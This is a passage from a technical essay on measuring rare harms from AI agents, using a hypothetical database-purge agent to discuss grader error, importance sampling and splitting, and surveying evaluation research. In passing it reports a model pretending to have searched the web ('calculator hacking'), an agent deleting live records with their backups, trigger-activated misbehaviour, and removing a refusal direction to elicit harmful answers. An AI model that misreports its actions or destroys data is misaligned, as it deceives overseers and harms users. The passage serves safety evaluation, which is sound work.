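A grader can also flag harmless runs. Suppose it does so once in 1,000 harmless runs, and the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000. Out of a million runs, 100 would be harmful. The grader would catch 60 of these and flag about 1,000 harmless runs, so only about 6% of the runs it flagged would be harmful.

With this grader, the company can't block every plan that gets a flag, because 95% of harmless plans would get at least one in 3,000 runs. A person has to check the flags first. Checking about three flags per 3,000 runs is little work, but it doesn't find the harms that the grader missed. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses one in ten correct flags, recall falls from 0.6 to 0.54.

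A tester can instead correct the rate of flags by calculation. The standard method is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let a be the false-alarm rate and f the share of runs that the grader flags. Flags come from harmful runs that it catches and harmless runs that it flags by mistake:

f = s × p + a × (1 − p), which gives p = (f − a) / (s − a).

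*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when s equals a, because the grader is then as likely to flag a harmless run as a harmful one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers.

The estimator works badly when harm is rare. In the example, real harms raise the flag rate only from 1.00 to 1.06 in 1,000. If the grader flags two of 3,000 runs, the estimated harm rate is negative. If it flags three, the estimate is zero, and if it flags four, the estimate is 1 in 1,800, more than five times the tolerated rate. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) notes that negative estimates are common and that the method treats the test's error rates as known exactly.

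Lee and colleagues give a formula for the estimate's variance that includes uncertainty about the grader. With harmful runs as the cases to count, it is

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − a)²,

where n is the number of simulated runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful runs that people labelled to measure the grader's accuracy. When p is tiny, the recall term almost vanishes but the false-alarm term does not. Even with unlimited simulated runs, the company would need about 1.1 million labelled harmless runs to bring the standard deviation down to half the tolerated rate.

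Epidemiologists faced this problem in an early survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the survey's updated estimate of the share of people infected, before weighting for demographics, was 1.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%. But the test's false-alarm rate could have been between 0.2% and 1.2%, and a reanalysis put the infected share between 0% and 2.1%. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) recommends Bayesian methods that include this uncertainty in the final estimate.

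Language models can have much higher false-alarm rates than that test. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The corrected estimate of the share of similar pairs is therefore zero whenever the model matches fewer than 3.2% of pairs. If a grader with the same accuracy judged simulated outcomes, harms in 1 in 10,000 of them would raise its flag rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

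No correction helps if the procedure misses every problem it should flag. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a food-ordering agent in commercial use. Its automated gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, which concerned quality rather than safety. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model grader noted a suspected bug in 125, yet the gate passed every one because it reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A company therefore has to measure the recall of the whole procedure, including the decision to block.

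### How accurately language models grade agents' runs

A script can check a database for missing records, but recognising other harms, such as sending confidential information to the wrong person, takes more judgement. Testers often leave that judgement to a language model.

Many studies report how often such a grader agrees with people:

- In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety labels on 269 of 300 conversations involving text and images (89.7%).
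- In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people labelled each of 160 agent runs and agreed with each other on 80%. Where they agreed, GPT-5.4 gave the same label 85.2% of the time.
- In *LPS-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 received safety criteria written for each case and matched the human consensus 96.2% of the time.

Case-specific criteria may explain some of the last result. But agreement is a poor measure of recall, because if one run in 10,000 is harmful, a grader that never flags anything is still right 99.99% of the time.

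Three studies measured false alarms as well as recall. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 1,000 agent runs, about half of them unsafe, and had people audit every label. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compared five graders on 5,219 runs from four collections, including R-Judge, which has mostly short runs, and MCPHunt, which has longer runs that test whether data leaks between connected services. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked Claude Sonnet 3.5's verdicts on agents with long-term memory against human labels for 855 pairs of responses.

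The table applies their results to the purge plan. The bound assumes that a person reviews the flags from 3,000 runs and correctly finds them all to be false.

| Grader and test | Source | Recall | False-alarm rate | Bound on harm rate | False flags in 3,000 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ATBench | Li and colleagues | 87% | 40% | 1.1 in 1,000 | 1,190 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, ATBench | Li and colleagues | 74% | 23% | 1.4 in 1,000 | 690 |
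| GLM-5.2, R-Judge | Wang and Gao | 88% | 0.8% | 1.1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| GLM-5.2, MCPHunt | Wang and Gao | 31% | 2% | 3.2 in 1,000 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, agents with memory | *Remembering More, Risking More* | 95–100% | 5–17% | 1.0 in 1,000 | 140–500 |

The two GLM-5.2 rows show how much recall can depend on the test. Longer runs seem to be harder to judge. Wang and Gao found that GLM-5.2's F1 fell from 78.5 on runs of 5 to 8 steps to 50.6 on runs of more than 16. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are real. GPT-5.2, an older model, correctly judged 90.8% of R-Judge's runs but only 69.0% of ATBench's. Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to ATBench's longer runs and delayed consequences.

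Some graders also fail to return a usable verdict. One of the five, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave a valid answer for only 58.8% of runs. The company should not count a run without a verdict as clean, and should either grade it again or have a person grade it.

### Why recall is hard to measure for rare harms

At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting 100 natural examples of harm takes about a million runs. People would have to label all of them, because checking only the flagged runs cannot reveal what the grader missed. Human annotators also miss defects. When two annotators independently read 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one of them had overlooked a real defect.

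Testers therefore look for harmful runs elsewhere or construct them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models on 328 risky runs from ToolEmu, the simulator in which GPT-4 imitates tools. The models recognised more than 98% of the risks when given an abstract description, but only 60% to 88% when shown the run itself. These figures may be too high for unfamiliar harms, because an automated evaluator picked out the risky runs before people filtered them, and any harm it missed was left out of the test.

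Another approach is to insert faults into correct runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, did this with a simulated customer-support agent, making 300 faulty runs with six types of fault. Four of the types did not change the agent's final reply. A grader that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the original, correct runs just as often, so its apparent recall was its false-alarm rate.

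When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, the model caught all the faults of those four types and flagged none of 100 correct runs. It still caught only 18% of the replies containing an invented promise, a weakness hidden by its overall recall of 86%. A majority vote of three attempts did not help. 100 correct runs are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the 95% interval extends to 3.6%. If the false-alarm rate were 3.6% and the harm rate were 1 in 10,000, only about one flag in 400 would identify actual harm.

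Mohammadi acknowledges that inserted faults may also differ from those an agent makes by itself. Li and colleagues warn against treating their synthetic runs as typical of deployed agents. When a harm depends on an agent's intentions, even the labels are uncertain. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model that deceives someone in a role-play may only be following instructions, and one trained to misbehave after a trigger phrase may be acting by reflex. The purge avoids this difficulty because harm there is defined by the state of the records.

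A grader's accuracy measured on one agent may not apply to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, s − a, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. If the company changes the model behind its agent, it may have to measure its grader's accuracy again.

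### Harms that appear after the run ends

Even a perfect grader misses harm that occurs after the run ends. Suppose the purge wrongly deletes live records and writes an unreadable archive, but the company keeps each backup for 30 days. When the run ends, the records still exist in yesterday's backup, so the run counts as harmless under the company's definition. The loss becomes irreversible a month later, when the last good backup expires.

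If only a share d of harms has appeared by the end of the run, the procedure's recall is d × s. With d at 0.5 and s at 0.6, the bound from 3,000 clean runs is 3.3 in 1,000. The company cannot estimate d from runs that all stop at the same point, but it can move the simulated clock forward 30 days and let the backups expire before grading the result.

Predicting a run's outcome from its first part is less dependable. *CatchBench* (2026) tested methods for predicting failure this way and scored them by how often they rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one. Guessing would score 0.5. The methods scored from 0.53 to 0.82 on coding tasks and from 0.54 to 0.65 on tau-bench, another set of agent tasks.

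Some harms build up over many runs. *Remembering More, Risking More* gave agents the same requests with an empty memory and with a memory filled by earlier work. If the purge agent keeps notes between jobs, a simulation that always starts with an empty memory cannot show any harm those notes might cause.

Short simulations can be adequate for other purposes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper on OpenAI's replay method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues simulate only the next response in a conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

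### Kinds of harm that nobody listed

Williams and colleagues used graders for 20 known categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and a separate automated audit to look for new ones. Before examining conversations from after the model's release, they registered a prediction that no new type of misbehaviour would occur at or above the lowest rate that their audit could be expected to detect.

They assumed that the audit would certainly find any new type appearing at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any type at or above the threshold, or 0.5% for each of the ten. For a type to have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, its expected number of appearances must be about 20. The sample had about 700,000 conversation turns, so the threshold was 20/700,000, or 0.00286% (about 1 in 35,000). The audit found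 no new type.

If one appearance were enough and there were only one new type, three expected appearances would suffice and the threshold would be about 1 in 233,000. Requiring ten appearances raises the required expected number from 3 to 15.7, and allowing for ten types raises it to 20. If the audit needed 100 appearances to detect a new type, the threshold would be about 1 in 5,500.

There is little evidence that ten appearances are enough. The only significant new type that Williams and colleagues knew of in these models was "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The audit would have found this in simulated conversations before release, but Williams and colleagues call this "limited positive evidence about sensitivity" because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour. The threshold also applies to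 each type separately, so ten types just below it could together occur about once in 3,500 turns.

Under the same assumptions, the company's 3,000 simulated purges would rule out only unforeseen kinds of loss that occur at least once in 150 runs. Ruling out kinds that occur as rarely as once in 10,000 runs would take 200,000 runs, and showing that ten such kinds together occur less than once in 10,000 runs would take two million.

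## Using importance sampling to reach rarer outcomes

In every test so far, simulated runs came from the operating distribution, so harm appeared in simulation only as often as it would in real use. This makes rare harms hard to find and even harder to measure. If the harm rate is p, the share of n independent runs that end in harm has a relative error (its standard deviation divided by p) of

√[(1 − p)/(n × p)].

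To estimate a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10%, the company needs about a million runs. That is 33 times the 29,956 clean runs that would support an upper bound at the same rate. For a harm rate of 1 in a billion, it needs 100 billion runs.

Importance sampling reduces this cost by making harm more frequent in the simulation and then correcting the result for the change.

### Reweighting the runs

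The tester draws runs from an altered distribution, called the proposal distribution. Let P(x) be the probability of a run x under the operating distribution and Q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution. Let h(x) be 1 if the run is harmful and 0 otherwise. The importance weight of a run is w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and the estimate of the harm rate from n runs is

[w(x₁)h(x₁) + w(x₂)h(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)h(xₙ)] / n.

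This estimate is right on average. Run x is drawn with probability Q(x) and then contributes h(x) × P(x)/Q(x), so its expected contribution is P(x) × h(x). Summing this over all possible runs gives p. This holds for any proposal that gives nonzero probability to every harmful run that could occur in real use.

In the earlier example of the fault with blank "last active" dates, one real run in 1,000 is on a fresh import and one in 50 of those loses live records, so the harm rate is 1 in 50,000. If the company starts half of its 3,000 simulated runs from fresh imports, it will see about 30 losses. Each loss has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 30 × 0.002/3,000 = 0.00002, which is the correct rate. The estimate has a relative error of about 18%, and matching that with runs drawn from the operating distribution would take about 1.5 million of them.

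### Choosing a proposal

The ideal proposal draws only harmful runs, in the same proportions as real use would produce them: Q(x) = P(x) × h(x)/p. Every weight then equals p, so a single run would give the exact harm rate. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing p, but it shows what to aim for. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the squared relative error as

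[(1 − r)/r + D/r] / n,

where r is the share of proposal runs that end in harm, and D measures how unevenly the proposal has amplified different harmful runs. D is zero if it has made them all more likely by the same factor. In the purge example r is 0.01 and D is zero.

The cross-entropy method searches a family of possible proposals for the one closest to the ideal. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of ln[ideal probability/proposal probability] over harmful runs as real use would produce them. The tester makes some pilot runs from a rough proposal, weights the harmful ones, and chooses the settings that maximise the sum of

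w(x) × h(x) × ln Q(x)

over the pilot runs. The tester can repeat this with new pilot runs until the settings stop changing, and then makes fresh runs for the estimate itself.

If the only setting is the share of runs that start from fresh imports, its best value is the fraction of the total weighted losses that occurred on fresh imports. In the example, all 30 losses occurred on fresh imports, so the method would recommend a share of 100% and the company would stop simulating any other database. One additional loss on an ordinary database would have a weight of about 2, compared with 0.06 for the other 30 combined, and would cut the recommended share to 3%. The method can therefore only direct runs towards harms that occurred in the pilot runs, and if none occurred, it cannot recommend a share.

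### What a clean record shows under altered sampling

Suppose a proposal makes every harmful run at least k times as likely as it is in real use. Then at least k × p of the proposal runs end in harm. If n runs are all clean, the rule of three limits that share to 3/n, so

p ≤ 3/(n × k).

With 3,000 clean runs and k = 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

This would easily meet the company's standard, but the factor k has to hold for every harmful run, including harms that nobody foresaw. Since a proposal's probabilities add up to 1, it can make a set of runs 100 times more likely only if those runs make up at most 1% of real use. Using k = 100 therefore means assuming that the other 99% of real runs are harmless. The company might have other grounds for that assumption. For example, if the database refused to delete any record with a recent date, only records with missing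 or wrong dates could be lost.

Without such grounds, altering the sampling can make the bound worse. Starting half the runs from fresh imports makes such runs 500 times as likely and all others half as likely. If all 3,000 runs were clean, the company could bound the rate of losses on fresh imports at 1 in 500,000. Its bound for losses of any kind would be 1 in 500, twice as high as with unaltered sampling.

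### How an estimate can miss most of the harm

Suppose the plan also destroys live records if a query times out between archiving and deletion. In real use, fresh imports cause losses with probability 0.00002 per run, and timeouts cause them with probability 0.0003. The total harm rate is 0.00032, more than three times the tolerated rate.

The company knows only about the imports. It refines its proposal until half of all runs end in an import loss, each with a weight of 0.00004. To save time, it also makes the simulated database respond very quickly, which reduces the probability of a timeout loss to 0.0000001 per run.

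A thousand draws from this proposal will produce about 500 losses and an estimate of 0.00002. That estimate is 16 times too low, although its calculated relative error is only 3%. Only one such test in 10,000 would include a timeout loss, which would have a weight of 3,000 and raise the estimate to about 3, an impossible value for a probability. The method is right on average, because 0.0001 × 3 + 0.00002 = 0.00032, but practically every test gives an estimate that is far too low. If 3,000 runs were drawn from the operating distribution instead, they would include a timeout loss 59% of the time.

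The calculated error is small because it comes from the same draws that missed the second route. For this reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against judging an estimate by the variance of its own sample. They prove that the number of draws needed is roughly e^L, where L is the average of ln[w(x)/p] over harmful runs, weighted by how often each would occur in real use. The example needs about 3 million draws.

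That figure is only a rough guide because, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out, averaging logarithms dampens the influence of rare, large weights. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to converge on the true rate as harms get rarer: for a harmful run drawn at random from those real use would produce, w(x)/p must almost certainly be small compared with the number of draws. Here 15 out of 16 real losses come from timeouts, for which w(x)/p is 9.4 million, so the company would need far more than 9.4 million draws, compared with far more than 3,125 if it sampled from the operating distribution. But the company can't calculate any of these figures because it doesn't know that the timeout route exists.

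### Mixtures that cap the weights

A tester can limit the importance weights by drawing a fraction α of the runs from a targeted distribution and the rest from the operating distribution. Every possible run then has at least 1 − α times its probability under the operating distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

With α at 0.5, no weight exceeds 2, and a timeout loss has a probability of at least 0.00015 per run. A thousand draws would still include no timeout loss 86% of the time, but 10,000 would include at least one 78% of the time. With the original proposal, 10,000 draws would have included one only 0.1% of the time.

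Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and the assurance company DNV have developed a certification method that uses such a mixture, and tested it on two simulated systems. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the method in three stages. A statistical model first learns where failures are likely, choosing new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The tester then draws extra runs from the risky region, and finally calculates an upper bound on the failure rate under normal operation. The bound comes from Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. With confidence 1 − β,

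p ≤ z + √[2V × ln(2/β)/n] + 7 × ln(2/β) / [3(n − 1)(1 − α)],

where z is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results.

In one test, a simulated drone had to stay within a range of heights for several seconds. The true failure rate was about 1.37%. With a million runs and a confidence level of 99.9999%, sampling from a mixture of normal operation and a learned risky region gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary sampling. The risky region did not contain all the failures, but the bound was still valid because part of the sample came from normal operation. In a test of a car braking behind another, with a failure rate of 0.845%, the mixture's bound also approached the true rate faster than the bound from ordinary sampling.

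These failures were about 100 times more common than the company's tolerated rate. For rarer harms, the last term of the formula becomes a problem because it stays the same however well the tester has targeted the risky region. Even if no run ended in harm, the company would need about 172,000 draws with α at 0.5 to support a rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, nearly six times as many as the ordinary zero-failure test requires. The mixture protects against unforeseen harms by assuming nothing about where they lie, so a test with no failures cannot support a stronger claim, as it could with the factor k. DNV adds that the guarantee also depends on the simulator and the assumed operating distribution being close enough to reality.

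### Plans with many steps

The drone and car tests changed only the starting conditions, so each run had one weight, however long it lasted. If the proposal also changes the agent's choices during the run, each changed choice has its own weight, and the run's weight is the product of them all.

Small changes add up quickly. Turning a 50–50 choice into a 35–65 one gives a weight with an average of 1 and a second moment (average square) of about 1.1. Over 100 such independent steps, the run's weight has a second moment of about 1.1^100, or 13,800. Most runs then have negligible weights and a few have enormous ones. A standard measure of effective sample size divides the number of runs by this second moment, so by that measure 3,000 runs are equivalent to less than one ordinary run. A proposal for a long plan should therefore change as few choices as possible.

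Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) avoided the problem by changing only the starting conditions. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, they tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for the researchers to learn what made it fall. They therefore trained a predictor on failures from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often, and used it to choose risky starting conditions. This assumes that the finished agent fails in ways similar to its weaker earlier versions. The company could try the same approach by having weaker models carry out the purge.

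| Task | Episodes to find one failure, ordinary sampling | Episodes to find one failure, with predictor | Episodes to estimate the rate, ordinary sampling | Episodes to estimate the rate, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The predictor made finding a failure 198 times more efficient for the typical driving agent and 3,100 times more efficient for the humanoid, but estimating the rate became only 14 and 34 times more efficient, respectively. Uesato and colleagues explain that the gain is smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent can fail, while a search can stop at the first failure.

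The estimates also helped in choosing between agents. Ordinary sampling found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the estimator with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using ordinary sampling.

### Rare single responses from language models

Research on language models has mostly concerned single responses. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models that received random strings of tokens. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token, for tokens where the true rate was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 model calls and checked the results against 4.3 billion random inputs.

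Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the model produce a rare token, with methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling can fail when such inputs are hard to find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds none of these inputs and estimates the probability as zero.

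The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton worked, wanted methods that do not require finding a harmful input. Its 2024 proposal, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, describes a hypothetical AI that causes a catastrophe only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. As with the purge and its backups, this estimate could be far too low if the features tend to occur together. The proposal acknowledges that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

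In these tests the input varied and the model always gave its most likely answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead studied the random variation in a model's answers to a fixed request. They first gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the safety training, and sampled 10,000 answers to each.

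| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the answers counted as harmful in the last column may be false alarms by the model that graded them. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if none of the answers were harmful. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B suggest that the grader was more accurate than that, at least on those models' answers.

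To estimate the rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model to use as the proposal. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, and partly removed it while the model was answering. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they mixed in the original model's probabilities at every token and switched back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose how much of the direction to remove, how much weight to give the original model's probabilities, and when to switch back.

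Returning control is especially useful for long answers, because every token after it has a weight of 1. Mixing at every token protects less against large weights than mixing whole runs. An equal mixture limits each token's weight to 2, but the limit on the product over 100 tokens is 2^100.

The method's estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to innocent questions, and the reduction was larger when the behaviour was rarer. But 10,000 ordinary samples cannot verify estimates far below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison excluded requests where those samples contained no harmful answer.

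Small changes in wording had much larger effects than these estimation errors. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimate rose to 19% for the riskiest rewording, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". If one user in 100 chose the second wording and the rest the first, the overall rate would be about 1 in 500. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the average over an operating distribution. Testing a purge plan with only one version of the agent's instructions could have the same problem.

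The method requires access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason before responding. Their formula for conversations with several turns multiplies the importance weights from every turn, so the growth in those weights becomes a problem again.

### Training a model to produce the rare event

The steering method needs examples of the harmful behaviour to build and adjust its proposal, and for very rare harms there may be none. Yang and colleagues instead trained the proposal with Iterative Unalignment. The tester defines the rare event and supplies a "surrogate", a score that can improve before the event has ever occurred. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the surrogate could reward a higher probability of the delete command. Training raises this score and penalises departures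 from the original model, and the penalty increases if the importance weights become too uneven.

Tests of the method covered 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with outputs of up to 50 tokens. Most events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment, because the models' token probabilities made it possible to check rates as low as 1 in a billion. The table shows how many GPT-2 samples it took for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability.

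| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples after training | Ordinary computing cost ÷ cost of new method, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token in 50 (average over ten events) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order in 10 tokens | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| The same three words in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
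| "the", "was", "people" in that order in 10 tokens | 1 in 9,700 | 29,000 | 256 | 0.42 |

The method saved a great deal of computation for the rarest events, but less when the event could happen in several ways. In the last row, where the probability is close to the company's tolerated rate, it took more than twice as much computation as ordinary sampling. Training a proposal for a single-token event used 38,400 outputs, more than the 29,956 clean runs the company would need for its upper bound. A tenfold error would also be too large for an estimate of 1 in 50,000, because the true rate could then be 1 in 5,000.

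Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect a missed route. The weights may look even only because the harmful outputs with large weights have not appeared in the sample. A surrogate based on the delete command would have the same weakness if the agent could also lose data by overwriting it. Yang and colleagues did not test the method on agents that use tools, and none of the language model studies above estimated harm rates for plans with many tool calls.

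### Why finding failures does not give a rate

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the number of failures it finds depends on how the testers search. Uesato and colleagues tested an agent that normally fell once in 110,000 episodes, and their search needed only 33 episodes to make it fall. Someone who knew only the search result might think the agent fell about 3% of the time.

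Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the tester can calculate the weights. The weights depend on how likely the search was to produce each case and how likely that case is in real use. Testers usually know neither. If a language model invents a phishing email to test an agent, nobody knows how often that email would arrive in practice. A search that finds no failures has the same problem, because the tester needs these probabilities to calculate the factor k in the bound.

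A failure found by a search can still give a lower limit on the plan's harm rate. If the search finds the fault with blank dates, the company can look up how often it purges fresh imports and simulate more of those purges to measure how often they lose records. The harm rate is at least the product of these two rates. The upper limit depends on the faults the search did not find.

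## Estimating rare outcomes from milder ones

The methods so far label each run harmful or harmless. A purge that wrongly deletes an active customer's record therefore counts as harmless if last night's backup has a good copy, just like a purge that never touched the record. If the grader also scores how close each run came to harm, runs without a loss can still help estimate how often losses occur. Splitting uses these scores to choose which runs to restart and continue. Extreme-value forecasting extrapolates from the distribution of the highest scores to rarer cases.

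### Reaching a rare harm in steps

Suppose the purge plan can cause an irreversible loss only if four things go wrong in turn:

1. The plan selects an active customer's record.
2. The copy to the archive fails.
3. The plan deletes the record anyway.
4. No backup that the company can restore contains the record.

Suppose also that the first happens in a tenth of runs, and each later one in a tenth of the runs that have got that far. Writing P(2 | 1) for the probability that a run reaches step 2 once it has reached step 1, the harm rate is

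p = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 2) × P(4 | 3) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000.

Splitting measures the four probabilities one at a time. The company makes 1,000 runs, and about 100 of them select an active record. It saves the state of the simulation when each of these runs selects the record, then restarts ten times from each saved state with new random choices. About 100 of the 1,000 restarted runs fail to archive the record, and the company repeats the process from those. After four rounds, it multiplies the four fractions.

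Each fraction is easy to measure because about 100 runs in each round reach the next step. If all the runs were independent, the squared relative errors would add up, and the final estimate would have a relative error of

√(4 × 0.9/100) = 0.19.

Drawing 4,000 runs from the operating distribution instead would give a relative error of 1.58, and 67% of such tests would contain no loss. It would take about 278,000 of these ordinary runs to match splitting's relative error of 0.19. The advantage of splitting grows as harm gets rarer, because each further tenfold drop in the harm rate adds only one round. For a harm rate of 1 in a billion and a relative error of 10%, splitting would need about 73,000 runs, compared with 100 billion ordinary runs.

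The tester often does not know in advance which steps lead to harm or how likely each one is. Adaptive multilevel splitting needs only a score that rises as a run approaches harm. After each round, the tester sets the next level at the score that the worst tenth of runs reached, then restarts from those runs. This continues until at least a tenth of the runs in a round end in harm. The estimated probability of harm is 0.1 raised to the number of completed levels, multiplied by the share of harmful runs in the last round.

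### Restarting a run partway

Splitting needs a simulator that can stop, save its state and resume. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which applies splitting to network failures, requires each checkpoint to include all the simulator state needed to restart. For the purge, this would include the database, the archive, the backups, the simulated clock, any unfinished queries and everything the agent has read so far. A company can copy its own databases, but it usually cannot rewind an outside service that the agent has called. Some randomness must also remain after the restart, or all ten runs from a saved state will end identically.

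Subset simulation, a related method from structural engineering, does not need saved states. The tester makes a small random change to the starting conditions of a high-scoring run and simulates the whole run again. If the new run also reaches the current level, the tester keeps it. Otherwise, the tester counts the old run again. The rule for proposing and accepting changes is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It keeps the starting conditions in the proportions that real use would produce among runs that reach the level.

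With either method, a restarted run resembles the run it came from, so 1,000 restarts provide less information than 1,000 independent runs. If ten runs from the same saved state have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the relative error in the example rises from 0.19 to about 0.40.

The problem is worse when a harm has several causes. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that the chains of altered runs can get trapped in one region and give inaccurate probabilities. Suppose fresh imports produce high scores early on, while half-finished imports do so only later. The worst tenth of the first round might then consist entirely of fresh imports, and no later round would explore half-finished ones. The company can check for this by repeating the procedure from new starting runs, but if the first round nearly always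 discards the half-finished imports, the repetitions will give the same wrong answer.

### Harms that give no warning

A harm as sudden as the loss at PocketOS has no intermediate steps from which to restart a simulation. Suppose that in one purge in 5,000, the agent issues a single command that deletes the live records together with their backups, whether or not anything has gone wrong before. The first 1,000 runs would have only an 18% chance of including such a purge. The agent might also issue the command in restarted runs, but these add little to the estimate because the second round represents only a tenth of real use, the third a hundredth and the fourth a thousandth.

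The same limitation applies when no run ends in a loss. If the first three rounds each give a probability of 0.1 and the fourth has no losses in 1,000 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003 for the last probability. If we ignore the errors in the earlier rounds and the similarity between restarts, the bound for losses that follow the four steps is 0.001 × 0.003, or about 1 in 330,000. For losses that skip the steps, the evidence comes mainly from the first 1,000 runs, which support a bound of only about 1 in 330. With 4,000 ordinary clean runs, the company could have claimed a bound of about 1 in 1,300 for all losses, which is much weaker than the splitting bound for losses that follow the steps but stronger for all others.

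### Tests on simulated rockets and cars

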